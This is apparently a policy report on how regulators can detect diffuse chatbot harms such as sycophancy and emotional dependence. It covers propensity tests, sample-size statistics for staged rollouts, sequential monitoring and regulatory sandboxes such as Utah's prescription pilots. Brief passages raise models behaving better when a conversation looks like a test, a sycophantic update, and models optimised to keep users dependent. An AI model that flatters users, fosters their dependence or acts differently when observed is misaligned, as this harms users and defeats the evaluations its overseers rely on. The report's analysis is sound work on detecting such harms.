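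The September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most capable model at its release, reports better results than GPT-5.6 Sol on emotional reliance among users under 18. The OpenAI *Deployment safety* page lists further updates from October. These scores come from the company that sells the models, but outsiders can run propensity tests too. In *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, Keeman and Keeman (2026) put three OpenAI models through 14 emotionally difficult scenarios and scored 2,100 replies. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o, thousands of users had protested that newer models had lost their empathy, but the three models' empathy scores were statistically indistinguishable. The users may have been reacting to something the scoring did not cover, or to the loss of a product they had become attached to, and a test of replies cannot show which.

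### The OpenAI and MIT studies

None of these tests estimates *p*. In March 2025, a month before the sycophancy update, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published two linked studies that came closer to doing so because they measured people as well as replies.

In one randomised trial, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it. The researchers assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined a mode (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) with a type of conversation (personal, impersonal or open-ended). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

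Voice chatbots at first seemed better than text chatbots at limiting loneliness and dependence, but this advantage shrank with heavy use, especially for chatbots with a neutral voice. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness compared with open-ended ones, but tended to reduce dependence. Across all groups, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent, and socialised less.

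The trial randomly assigned voice and topic, so it supports conclusions about their effects, but not about the effects of heavy use. Participants chose how long to spend with the chatbot, and lonely people may have chosen to talk to it more. Every group used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare users with non-users. With only 981 participants across nine groups, it also could not detect a rise as small as the invented chatbot's.

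The other study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), used automated classifiers to look for emotional cues in more than three million conversations and surveyed over 4,000 users. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the most emotional conversations, which supports calculating harm group by group.

Neither study varied the behaviour that a propensity test counts. To estimate *p* for sycophancy, researchers would have to assign similar users to a more and a less sycophantic version of a model and follow both groups for months. Developers already assign users this way in A/B tests, so most of the extra work would be asking people about their lives afterwards. Deliberately giving people a worse version would be hard to justify, but a developer could test a less sycophantic one on half its users before releasing it to everyone.

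OpenAI was already researching emotional reliance before the April update, but it later admitted that this work was not part of its release process at the time.

### Objections to dividing the work

A model may behave better when a conversation looks like a test, which would make the measured rate too low. OpenAI says in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that awareness of being tested limits what its alignment evaluations can establish, and that seeing no failures does not prove a model reliable in other settings. Those evaluations mainly test things such as whether a model stays within its authorised tasks. They do not show that models hide a tendency to encourage dependence, but a regulator would be unwise to assume that models don't.

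Deployment simulation reduces this problem. According to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the conversations lack most of the cues that reveal a test because they are real. The developer can also apply the same measurement after release and compare the two rates. If the rate after release is well above the rate in the test, something is wrong with the test.

Scores can also depend on wording. In *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,188 items from 19 public safety benchmarks in several ways and gave them to 18 models. Scores were 14 to 37 points lower when the researchers counted each model's worst response to an item instead of the average. Some of that drop is expected, because the worst of several results can't be above their average, but its size still makes a single score for a model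 hard to trust. Items on harmful manipulation were the least likely to keep their original meaning when rewritten, so a test of persuasion is especially hard to reword without changing what it measures.

A deeper objection is that the procedure is circular. Setting a limit on *r* requires an estimate of *p*, but nobody can estimate *p* for a new behaviour until people have been exposed to it for some time. The usual response is to forbid any version from behaving worse than the last. This rule needs no estimate of *p*, and it would have stopped the April update if OpenAI had been measuring sycophancy. But it treats the existing rate as acceptable merely because it exists, and it can't be applied to a first product, which has no earlier version.

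A regulator can instead set a provisional limit from a cautious guess and fix a date for revising it. In the example, guessing that *p* is 2% would give a limit of 1%, and a later finding that *p* was only 1% would let the regulator relax the limit to 2%. A limit that is too strict can also do harm, because a chatbot that avoids every sign of warmth may fail lonely people it could have helped. For minors, whose dependence is harder to repair, the first guess should still err towards strictness.

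Developers will also train their models to pass whatever test decides a release. GPT-5 Instant's mental health score rose from 25.1% to 94.4% in two months, which may reflect a real improvement, but the score alone cannot show whether users are better off. Monitoring therefore has to measure something other than the behaviour in the test. If scores keep improving while the surveys find no fewer people in trouble, the test is no longer a good guide to whether users are better off.

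The table applies the procedure to five harms. A regulator would have to request the test for shifts in opinion, since OpenAI has removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework. For loss of skills, the link between behaviour and harm is still largely a hypothesis. *The Watchtower Imperative* proposes that handing a task to AI does more damage while a person is still learning it, but leaves this for researchers to measure.

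| Harm | Test before release: how often does the model... | Monitor after release |
|---|---|---|
| Bad decisions encouraged by flattery | endorse a plan that is clearly unwise from the user's own account? | Follow-up surveys on whether users acted on advice and what happened |
| Emotional dependence | present itself as a substitute for other people during long simulated conversations? | Repeated surveys of the same users on time with friends and failed attempts to cut down |
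| Worsening of delusions or mania | affirm a delusion or encourage a user to stop treatment? | Clinic and hospital records, compared with patients who do not use chatbots |
| Gradual shifts in opinion | give a one-sided answer to a neutral political question? | Repeated polls of users and similar non-users |
| Loss of skills | hand a complete answer to a learner who asked for help in solving a problem? | Yearly tests of people working without AI |

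## Staged rollout: how many users it takes to see a harm

To find out whether a new version of a chatbot harms people, someone has to compare users who have it with similar users who do not. A staged rollout can supply both groups if the developer picks the first users at random and leaves the others on the old version long enough. Detecting diffuse harms this way takes many users and a long time.

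### The sample-size formula

Let *p*₁ be the share of users whom the old version harms in a year, *p*₂ the share whom the new version harms, and *p̄* the average of the two. Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, give a standard approximation for the number of users *n* needed in each of two equal groups:

*n* = [*a* × √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *b* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]² / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

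The constant *a* sets the risk of a false alarm. It is 1.96 at the usual 5% significance level, meaning a study of two equally harmful versions will wrongly report a difference one time in 20. The constant *b* sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real difference. It is 0.84 for 80% power.

For the invented chatbot, *p*₁ is 0.010 and *p*₂ is 0.011. Both square roots come to about 0.144, so the top of the fraction is (2.80 × 0.144)², or about 0.163. The bottom is 0.001², or one millionth. The study therefore needs about 163,000 users in each group, followed for a year.

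Groups of that size would produce about 1,630 cases on the old version and 1,793 on the new. Chance alone typically moves the difference between them by about 58 cases, and the real difference of 163 is 2.8 times as large. With only 100,000 users in each group, the expected difference is 100 cases, and it must exceed 89 to count as significant. That would happen about 59% of the time, so a regulator who relied on this study would miss the harm about four times in ten.

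The table shows how many users are needed in each group to detect different rises from 1.0%, at the same significance and power. The last column assumes that the harm builds up evenly over the year, so one month produces a twelfth of the cases.

| New yearly rate | Extra cases a year among 10 million users | Users per group, one year | Users per group, one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 100,000 | 2,300 | 28,000 |
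| 1.5% | 50,000 | 7,700 | 94,000 |
| 1.2% | 20,000 | 43,000 | 518,000 |
| 1.1% | 10,000 | 163,000 | 2.0 million |
| 1.05% | 5,000 | 637,000 | 7.7 million |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the sample needed. Medical trials are usually designed to detect much larger differences. *Outcome measurements in orthopedic* gives the example of two treatments for broken ankles, where 5% of patients need a second operation after one and 10% after the other. To detect that difference, 433 patients per group are enough.

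A one-month stage would need 4 million of the chatbot's 10 million users to detect the rise to 1.1%. Detecting a rise to 1.05% would take more users than the chatbot has. Even these figures are optimistic, because if dependence takes six months to develop, a one-month stage will find no extra cases, however many people take part.

Suppose a regulator wants to detect any change that adds 10,000 cases a year, and the chatbot has 500 million users instead of 10 million. The rise in risk is now only one in 50,000, so a year-long study would need about 390 million users in each group. Two groups of that size would require 780 million users, more than the chatbot has, so no trial on its own users could reliably detect the change.

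### Getting more from the same users

The two groups can be different sizes. If the developer gives the new version to a random 1% of the chatbot's users, or 100,000 people, and compares them with 400,000 users of the old version, power rises from 59% to about 80%. It reaches 87% if the comparison group includes all 9.9 million remaining users. Enlarging the comparison group is cheap if the outcome is in existing health records, but expensive if measuring it takes a survey.

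A developer can also do the reverse, giving the new version to 99% of users and keeping a random 1% on the old one. Such a *holdout group* reveals about as much as a 1% stage. It lets the developer release quickly and still measure the harm, but if the new version is harmful, it causes about 9,900 extra cases during the year instead of 100.

Studying the people most at risk can reduce the required sample far more. If all 10,000 extra cases fall on 200,000 adolescents, a study needs only about 210 adolescents in each arm to detect the five-percentage-point rise in their risk. A regulator with good reason to suspect that one group is vulnerable should demand a separate result for it. The protocol has to name the groups in advance, because an analyst who tests 20 of them will probably find a "significant" difference in at least one by chance.

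A score also provides more information than a yes or no. Suppose the harmed users are those with the top 1% of scores on a dependence questionnaire, scores follow a bell curve, and the new version raises everyone's score by the same small amount. A shift of 0.036 standard deviations would then raise the share above the cut-off from 1.0% to 1.1%, and comparing average scores would detect it with about 12,000 users per group. But if the new version badly affects a few people and leaves the rest alone, the average hardly moves and this method fails. It would be sensible to measure both the average and the share above the cut-off.

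The OpenAI and MIT trial of 981 people had about 109 in each of its nine groups. By the same formula, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups only if that difference was at least about 0.4 standard deviations, ten times the shift in this example.

A regulator may also want different error rates. The conventional 5% significance and 80% power allow a 20% chance of missing a harm but only a 5% chance of a false alarm, which is an odd preference for a safety test. Setting both at 10% would take about 178,000 users per group, 9% more than the conventional 163,000. If a fifth of users stop answering the survey, the conventional design needs 204,000 per group. That correction works only if people drop out at random, and someone who has become dependent on a chatbot may be less willing to answer questions about it.

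### The rule of three

Some harms are so rare that a rollout stage may produce no cases. If nobody among *n* users suffers the harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no cases would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*.

Suppose the harm is a user ending up in hospital after stopping a medicine on the chatbot's advice. If 100,000 people use the new version for a year without a single case, the yearly rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, which would mean 300 cases a year among all 10 million users. If the stage lasts only a month, also without a case, it covers about 8,300 person-years of use, and there could be as many as 3,600 cases a year.

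*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that drug safety specialists also apply the rule to subgroups. If 2,000 of the 100,000 users are adolescents, the limit for them is 1.5 in 1,000, 50 times the limit for the whole group. A rollout with no serious incidents may therefore provide very little evidence about the risk to adolescents.

The rule fails when the harm also has other causes. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting* describes a study of a painkiller in 1,250 patients, where finding no cases of liver trouble would have put the rate below 2.4 in 1,000. But the researchers expected about 16 cases regardless of the drug, so they added a control group. Emotional dependence also has many causes besides chatbots, so studies of it need a control group too. A count of zero is also worthless if nobody looked properly,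 which is why *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers to ask how thorough the search for harm was and how long it lasted.

### When users affect the control group

All these calculations assume that one user's behavior doesn't affect other users, which is false for many diffuse harms. A user who withdraws from friends also deprives them of company, and some of those friends may be in the control group. Suppose the new version raises the yearly rate to 1.1% among its own users and to 1.04% among the controls who know them. The measured rise would be 0.06 percentage points instead of 0.1. Detecting it would take about 460,000 users per group, and the estimate would be 40% too low however many users were in the trial.

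Other effects appear only when most people use a system. If nearly all students have a chatbot that writes good essays, schools may stop assigning essays, and then even students who avoid the chatbot lose the practice. A trial on 1% of students would not show this effect, because teachers would still be assigning essays to everyone.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, build both problems into an economic model of limited releases. The harm that users do to other people grows with the number of users, and a test on μ people produces useful information with probability (μ/κ)^α, where κ is the number of people that makes information certain. If κ is the whole population, a release to 1% of people has a 1% chance of being informative when α = 1 and a 10% chance when α = 0.5. The economists assume this function and do not estimate it, so the model gives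 a reason why a small stage may be uninformative but does not show how often that happens.

Developers can reduce the problem by assigning whole towns or schools to a version, so that most of the people who influence each other have the same one. The cost comes from the fact that people in one town resemble each other. They share an economy, schools and local news, so 1,000 of them provide less information than 1,000 people from all over the country. The *design effect* is the factor by which the sample must grow:

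design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × ICC

Here *m* is the number of users in each town and ICC, the *intraclass correlation*, is the share of the variation in the outcome that lies between towns rather than between people in the same town. Even an ICC of 0.001 gives a design effect of 1 + 999 × 0.001, or about 2, when each town has 1,000 users. The study now needs 326,000 users in each group, spread over 326 towns.

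Adding users in the same towns soon adds little power. With 10,000 users per town, the design effect is 11, and each group needs 1.8 million users in about 180 towns. At this ICC, no study with fewer than about 163 towns per group can reach 80% power, even if every resident takes part. A regulator planning such a study should therefore first check that enough towns are available.

A developer can release a new version to towns in random order and still reach everyone in the end. But assignment by town cannot capture an effect on a national election or job market. Measuring such effects requires comparing countries, which are few and differ in many other ways.

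### Looking at the data every week

People who suspect a harm don't want to wait a year to look at the results, but each look is another chance for a false alarm. An analyst who applies the usual 5% significance test at five evenly spaced points will raise a false alarm in about 14% of studies, and one who tests every week for a year will do so in almost a third.

*Sequential tests* solve this by requiring stronger evidence at each look, so that the total risk of a false alarm stays at 5%. Statisticians call dividing this risk among the looks *alpha spending*. Pocock's method applies the same threshold at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's method is very strict early and close to the ordinary test at the end. For a harm, Pocock's method is usually the better choice because it stops a badly harmful version sooner, though with four looks it raises the maximum sample by about a fifth.

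Vaccine regulators have monitored for harms during rollout for two decades. *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems* (Davis, 2013) describes the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a collaboration between the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and health plans with over nine million members. The Datalink sped up its work partly because of RotaShield, a rotavirus vaccine. Over 500,000 infants received at least one dose between its licensing in 1998 and its withdrawal, and later studies found that it raised the risk of a bowel obstruction more than 20-fold in the days after vaccination. Researchers replayed old records as if they had arrived weekly and found that monitoring would have identified the problem relatively easily. The CDC's partners began routine monitoring in 2005.

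The first method used was the *sequential probability ratio test*, which compares how well two hypotheses explain the cases so far: no increase in risk, and an increase of a chosen size. The analyst has to choose that size in advance, which caused problems. Suppose past records lead an analyst to expect 100 cases and 120 occur. The logarithm of the probability of 120 cases under the raised risk, divided by their probability under no increase, is 120 × ln(*R*) − 100 × (*R* − 1), where *R* is the factor by which risk is assumed to have risen. For *R* = 1.2 the result is +1.9, which favours a raised risk. For *R* = 2 it is −16.8, which strongly favours no increase. An analyst testing for a doubling would therefore take a real 20% increase as evidence of safety.

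Martin Kulldorff, a biostatistician on the project, developed a *maximised* version of the test that doesn't require the analyst to choose *R*. It uses whichever increase best fits the cases, here 1.2, and signals when the result passes a threshold that allows for all the planned looks. A threshold of about 4 is typical for long monitoring. If the invented chatbot's harm doubled, 100,000 users would typically produce enough cases to pass it in about four days. A rise from 1.0% to 1.1% would take about ten months, even if the harm built up evenly and the analyst knew the old rate exactly.

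The method has successfully detected large effects. Davis reports that it found a doubled risk of seizures after a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox, compared with giving the chickenpox vaccine separately. Further analyses confirmed the finding, and the CDC changed its advice for young children.

In one early failure, an older whooping cough vaccine at first seemed to cause fewer seizures than its safer replacement. The newer vaccine probably looked worse because the health plans had become better at recording seizures over the same years. A chatbot developer who compares this winter's users with last summer's could make the same mistake, because loneliness may vary with the season. The developer can guard against this by keeping a randomly chosen group of users on the old version over the same period.

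*Real-Time Pharmacovigilance* (Gandhi, Iannacone and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 18 recent studies of this kind. Fourteen used historical rates for comparison and only six followed up with a more rigorous study. The reviewers, all employees of the vaccine maker Pfizer, warn that the method has low power to detect small increases and that some early signals fade, as did an apparent fivefold rise in a nerve disorder after a shingles vaccine. They found no such studies of medicines other than vaccines, and suggest that the method suits vaccines because exposure is brief and any harm usually follows soon afterwards.

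Chatbot use is prolonged, and its harms don't appear within a fixed number of days. The precedent is therefore good for sudden harms, such as a psychiatric emergency, but much weaker for dependence or lost skills. *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* points out that weekly tests also rely on earlier data staying the same. But health records arrive late, and some vaccine studies wait 12 weeks for them. AI developers have a similar problem with their automated classifiers. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* warns that small differences in how the company measures rare conversations can significantly change the numbers it reports.

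### How AI developers staged releases in 2025 and 2026

AI developers already have the tools for such studies, but they have mostly used them for other purposes. In its A/B tests of new ChatGPT models, OpenAI compares users' ratings, their preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. After such a test, OpenAI rolled out the sycophantic update of April 2025 to all users over two days. It later planned to add an "alpha" phase for some releases, in which interested users would try a model early and comment on it. These users may notice an odd personality, but because they volunteer, they are not a random sample.

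A/B tests can also favor harmful updates. A forum post, *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, argues that choosing updates by such tests will implicitly train models to keep people coming back. The post presents no measurements of this effect, but the risk is plausible because a version that makes people dependent will score well on usage metrics.

The live tests of GPT-5.1 in November 2025 came closer to measuring harm, because they counted bad replies in sensitive conversations. GPT-5.1 Instant's decline on emotional reliance also seemed to appear in live use, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI released the model, continued measuring and promised to investigate. It did not publish how many users the tests included or how long they ran, so outsiders could not tell how large a deterioration the tests might have missed.

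The most prominent staged releases of 2026 were responses to the risk of cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic released a safer version of Mythos, its model most capable of hacking, in June, and that an Anthropic manager called the release "deliberately more conservative". OpenAI followed with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. It planned to start with a limited set of organisations and reach all paying ChatGPT subscribers "over the coming days" (quoted in Willison, *GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). OpenAI restricted the most advanced hacking capabilities to a small group of testers and planned to widen access for defensive work later.

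Starting with businesses makes sense for cyberattacks. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports that this order was meant to let businesses deal with vulnerabilities. The stages are of little use for detecting diffuse harms, because a few days is too short and paying subscribers differ from other users in ways that no comparison can fully adjust for. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for Astra covers hacking, resistance to misuse, unauthorised actions and safer replies, including to minors, but not outcomes in users' lives.

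OpenAI's accounts of these releases don't mention keeping a group of users on an older version for months as a control. The company may have such groups for commercial reasons without saying so. If it does, it could at modest cost add questions about friends, sleep and failed attempts to cut down on use.

### What a regulator should require

A regulator should settle the design before the new version reaches any users, because a developer who chooses the outcome measure afterwards can pick one that makes the new version look good. For the invented chatbot, the main outcome might be whether a user scores above a fixed cut-off on a dependence questionnaire, with the average score and time spent with friends as secondary measures. Both groups should answer the same questions on the same dates, and somebody other than the developer should hold the answers.

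The *smallest effect of interest* is the smallest rise in harm that would change the regulator's decision. It is a judgement about how much harm is acceptable, and Hickey and colleagues stress that a statistician cannot supply it. The regulator should state it both as a rate and as a number of people, such as 0.1 percentage points and 10,000 cases a year. The formula then gives the sample size, and a developer who says it is too large has to say which harm the smaller study would miss.

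The study should last as long as the harm takes to develop. For dependence, that probably means at least six months, and a year would be safer. But AI models do not stay in use that long. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models for ChatGPT on 6 August 2026 and Astra four weeks later, so a year-long study of either would describe a product that few people still used.

A developer can avoid this problem by using a holdout group to test a year of updates together. It would keep a random 1% or 2% of users on an older version, give them urgent safety fixes, and compare them with everyone else at the end of the year. The comparison would show whether the product had become more harmful, but not which update was responsible. Running the old model costs money. Its users also miss improvements, so the developer should let them leave, but still count them as part of the holdout group in the analysis, since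 dropping them would undo the random assignment. A holdout exposes too many people to a new kind of change, such as a first companion mode for teenagers, so the regulator should instead require a long stage with few users.

The stopping rule needs criteria for expanding the rollout as well as for halting it. The developer would check the data every three months and halt the rollout if the evidence of harm passed the sequential threshold. It would expand the rollout only if the upper limit of the estimated rise fell below the smallest effect of interest. Finding no significant difference is not enough to justify expansion. Suppose a year-long study with 100,000 users in each group finds 1,000 cases on the old version and 1,050 on the new. The difference is not significant, but the 95% interval runs from about 4,000 fewer cases a year to 14,000 more among the chatbot's 10 million users.

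Showing that the rise is below 0.1 percentage points takes about 155,000 users per group if the two versions are equally harmful, nearly as many as detecting a rise of that size. Many studies will therefore end without detecting such a rise or ruling it out. The rule has to state in advance what happens then, because otherwise the developer will read an inconclusive result as permission to continue. A reasonable default would be to stay at the current stage and enlarge the sample for adults, and to withdraw the new version for minors until the developer has better evidence.

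## Regulatory sandboxes and what they can show

A regulatory sandbox is a trial that is smaller and more closely supervised than most staged rollouts. A firm applies to a regulator because existing rules forbid its product or fit it badly. If the regulator accepts, the trial runs for a fixed period and ends with a report. Sandboxes work well for harms that a supervisor can recognise in a single case, but they include far too few people to reveal most diffuse harms.

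### From British finance to the EU AI Act

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) opened the first regulatory sandbox to applicants in 2016, and firms used it to test new lending, investment and payment products. The law professor Hilary Allen writes in *Regulatory Sandboxes*, a 2025 article in the *Georgetown Journal of International Law*, that selected firms launch a product on a small scale with fewer rules and less risk of enforcement, and in return the regulator learns about the technology by overseeing the trial. By 2023 there were about 100 sandboxes worldwide, in fields including self-driving cars and legal practice.

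Articles 57 to 61 of the EU AI Act adapt the idea to AI. Article 57 requires every member state to run at least one AI sandbox or share one with other states. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, moved the deadline for this from 2 August 2026 to 2 August 2027. It came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds that the EU's AI Office may now run its own sandbox, with priority for smaller companies.

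*Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (Buscemi, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) breaks the EU process into 29 activities. In outline, a firm seeks guidance, applies, prepares for the trial with the national authority, and tests its system under supervision. It then receives an exit report, which it can use as evidence in a later audit. Some monitoring continues after the trial. Participation is voluntary, and the firm remains liable for any damage. The main benefit to the firm is advice on how to comply with the EU AI Act. Buscemi and colleagues also interpret the Act as allowing an authority to postpone some duties, such as record-keeping, if this does not endanger fundamental rights. They wrote before there were any official guidelines, so practice may differ.

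Article 60 also allows firms to test high-risk systems on people outside a sandbox, generally with their informed consent under Article 61. As adopted in 2024, it limited a test to six months, extendable once by another six. That could be long enough for emotional dependence to develop, but most general chatbots are not high-risk systems under the Act.

### Utah's prescription pilot

Utah waives rules more readily. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) traces the programme to Senate Bill 149 of 2024, which lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy and its licensing division sign "regulatory mitigation agreements". In these agreements, the state promises a firm that it will not enforce particular rules against it for a limited time.

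The best-known agreement is with Doctronic, a company whose AI system renews prescriptions. The contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, 2026), dates from October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once. A patient proves their identity and photographs the label of their medicine. The system checks the prescription against a database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness, then either approves a renewal of 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a physician. The list of 192 medicines includes antidepressants, blood thinners and contraceptives, but no controlled substances. Patients can still sue if the system harms them, and privacy law still applies.

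Physicians review every renewal for the first 250 patients before it reaches a pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, they review every decision after it is made, and then they review 5–10% of renewals each month. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, drawing on a report by Politico, gives the first figure as 250 prescriptions per class of medicine, but the contract counts patients across the whole system.

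Suppose the physicians find no dangerous errors among the first 250 patients. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3/250, or 1.2%, which would mean 1,200 dangerous renewals for every 100,000 patients. An error that affects one patient in 1,000 has only a 22% chance of appearing among these 250. If the physicians also find no dangerous errors among the next 1,000 patients, the upper limit falls to 0.24%. Both limits assume that reviewers catch every mistake.

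The early results came from Doctronic's own physicians, though the state has since started an independent review. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that in the first five months the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information and a second physician reviewed the case. At least one of the two approved 97% of the recommended renewals. That figure favors the system, because the second physician saw only the cases the first had doubted and so could only raise the approval rate. The system referred the remaining 28% of all cases to a physician, who found the referral overly cautious about a third of the time.

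Utah had received no reports of serious safety incidents after about three months, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers had found weaknesses that a user could deliberately exploit, but the Office judged that ordinary users were unlikely to be harmed. It also acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

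Doctronic's contract lists what to measure but sets no minimum scores. The Utah Department of Commerce's later agreement with another firm, Legion, improves on this by setting them. Legion's system, which renews psychiatric prescriptions, must agree with physicians on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. But a system with a true agreement rate of 97% would still pass the first stage about 13% of the time.

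### What Utah changed

On 20 April 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) urged the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot, writing that it had learned of the agreement only after the fact. The state refused, and the Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) pointed out that a physician was still reviewing every renewal.

HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that Utah removed two drugs from Doctronic's list. Nolla Health later became the first company to meet the board before winning approval, and a physician chosen by the board oversees the reviews of its system's prescriptions. The system has issued new prescriptions for acne creams and gels since October 2026. Physicians check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and afterwards for the next 400. If they found no errors,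 the upper 95% confidence limit on the error rate would be about 3% after the first stage and 0.6% after the second. Those limits are easier to accept for a skin cream than for a blood thinner.

The state has been slower to change its laws. It still had to waive the licensed-prescriber requirement before Nolla could start, so the Doctronic pilot had not led to a general rule on prescribing by AI. In March 2025, Utah did pass H.B. 452, which requires mental-health chatbots to disclose that they are not human and restricts what their suppliers may do with users' health data. The Office had studied such chatbots, and Government Technology lists ElizaChat, which develops one, among the firms with agreements. But the law passed only a year after the one that created the Office. That was too soon for any sandbox trial to have shown how a chatbot affects people over several years, though a disclosure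 requirement does not depend on such evidence.

### Too few people for a diffuse harm

Detecting a rise in the hypothetical chatbot's yearly rate from 1.0% to 1.1% takes about 326,000 people, split evenly between the old and new versions and followed for a year. Doctronic's first two stages have 1,250 patients and no control group. A sandbox of that size with the same even split would have 80% power only if the new version raised the yearly rate to at least about 3.3%. Across 10 million users, that increase would mean about 230,000 extra cases a year.

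A regulator could enlarge the sandbox, but would then lose the close supervision that makes it useful. Reviewers would need about 27,000 hours to spend five minutes on each of 326,000 people. Participants also volunteer and know they are in a trial, so they may be more careful than later users.

A longer trial of renewals would face a different difficulty. A physician who reads a case can see that the system has approved the wrong dose. But patients who can renew a prescription from home may also go to fewer check-ups, and their blood pressure may be worse a few years later, even though no single renewal looked wrong. Doctronic's contract sensibly limits the number of renewals before a patient has to see a clinician, but finding out whether the limit is low enough would require comparing these patients' health records with those of similar patients for years.

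The table applies the same reasoning to a companion chatbot in a sandbox with 1,250 users over six months.

| Question | Could the sandbox answer it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Does the chatbot refer a suicidal user to a person? | Yes, if testers also stage such conversations | If it fails one time in ten, 50 conversations will almost certainly include a failure |
| Do users take a break when the chatbot suggests one? | Yes | Many users will receive the suggestion, and the developer can see what they do next |
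| Does an age check stop children from signing up? | Largely | Testers can try to get past it |
| Does a new version raise dependence from 1.0% to 1.1% a year? | No | The study needs about 326,000 people and a full year |
| Do users lose social skills over five years? | No | The trial ends too soon |
| Do schools or employers change because most people use chatbots? | No | Almost nobody outside the trial has the product |

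The first three questions are still worth asking. A companion chatbot that fails to refer suicidal users to help should not reach 10 million people, and a regulator can test for this failure cheaply. But a developer could present a successful trial as evidence that its product is safe in general. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* describes a related worry about Utah from the health policy scholar Michelle Mello, which is that once a system has won acceptance, its developer may change it considerably without facing the same scrutiny again. A good result for one version would then be weak evidence about the version people use.

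### Whether sandboxes teach regulators anything

Most of the evidence on regulatory sandboxes comes from finance and concerns the participating firms. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements found that joining the FCA's sandbox increased the money young firms raised by about 15% on average. Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2024) reanalysed the British data and found no statistically significant overall effect once they allowed the effect to differ between groups of entrants. Even the favourable result is hard to interpret, because investors may have learned something useful from the trials or may simply have treated admission as an endorsement.

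Allen mainly objects that such figures do not show whether regulation improved or whether the products benefited the public. The Bank's economists themselves warn that their results do not show that sandboxes increase welfare. Allen also doubts that regulators can learn much from firms that choose to apply, because this group leaves out firms that comply with existing law without help and firms that claim the law does not apply to them. A regulator who has picked a firm and spent months helping it may also come to want it to succeed.

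Allen cites more direct evidence about learning from Douglas Sarro's study of how Canadian regulators used sandboxes for cryptocurrency trading platforms. The regulators tended to act on a risk only if it resembled one they knew from ordinary securities, or after it had harmed enough consumers to attract public attention. This finding is discouraging for diffuse harms, which are often unfamiliar and attract attention late. Allen also cites a 2019 report for the UN Secretary-General's adviser on financial inclusion, which found that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without a live trial. Almost two-thirds of the regulators interviewed had significantly underestimated what a sandbox would cost them.

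Defenders reply that both critics and supporters have judged sandboxes by the wrong standard. They argue that a sandbox exists mainly to help regulators learn and should be designed for that, even if it produces no successful firms. There is some evidence that regulators do learn. Alaassar and colleagues (2020) interviewed regulators from five jurisdictions and concluded that working with firms had improved the regulators' understanding of the technology's risks and of the limits of their own rules. Macrae and Ansell (2024) studied a British sandbox for AI in medical diagnosis and found that it let officials explore what they did not know. These studies make it plausible that officials come away better informed, although people who have run a sandbox have some reason to speak well of it. The studies do not show that the rules written afterwards were better.

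The Foundation for American Innovation's *Learning from Utah's AI Regulatory Sandbox* (2026) praises Utah for giving one agency broad power to waive rules, but concedes that deals with individual firms risk favouritism and are slow to extend to others. It proposes that sandboxes move on to waivers for any firm that meets a set performance standard. This is reasonable for prescription renewals, since physicians can agree on what a bad renewal looks like, but nobody could yet write such a standard for emotional dependence.

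Utah's experience partly supports each side. The trial on real cases showed the state how often Doctronic's system referred patients unnecessarily, which it could not have learned by talking to the company. But a licensed physician authorised every renewal in the first stage, so the company could probably have produced the same figures without a waiver. The consultation with the licensing board before Nolla's pilot was probably a response to the board's protest, which was not prompted by the trial's data. A regulator considering a sandbox should therefore first ask whether a trial under the existing rules would answer the same question, and relax a rule only if it would not.

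## Limiting the pace of release when harm may be irreversible

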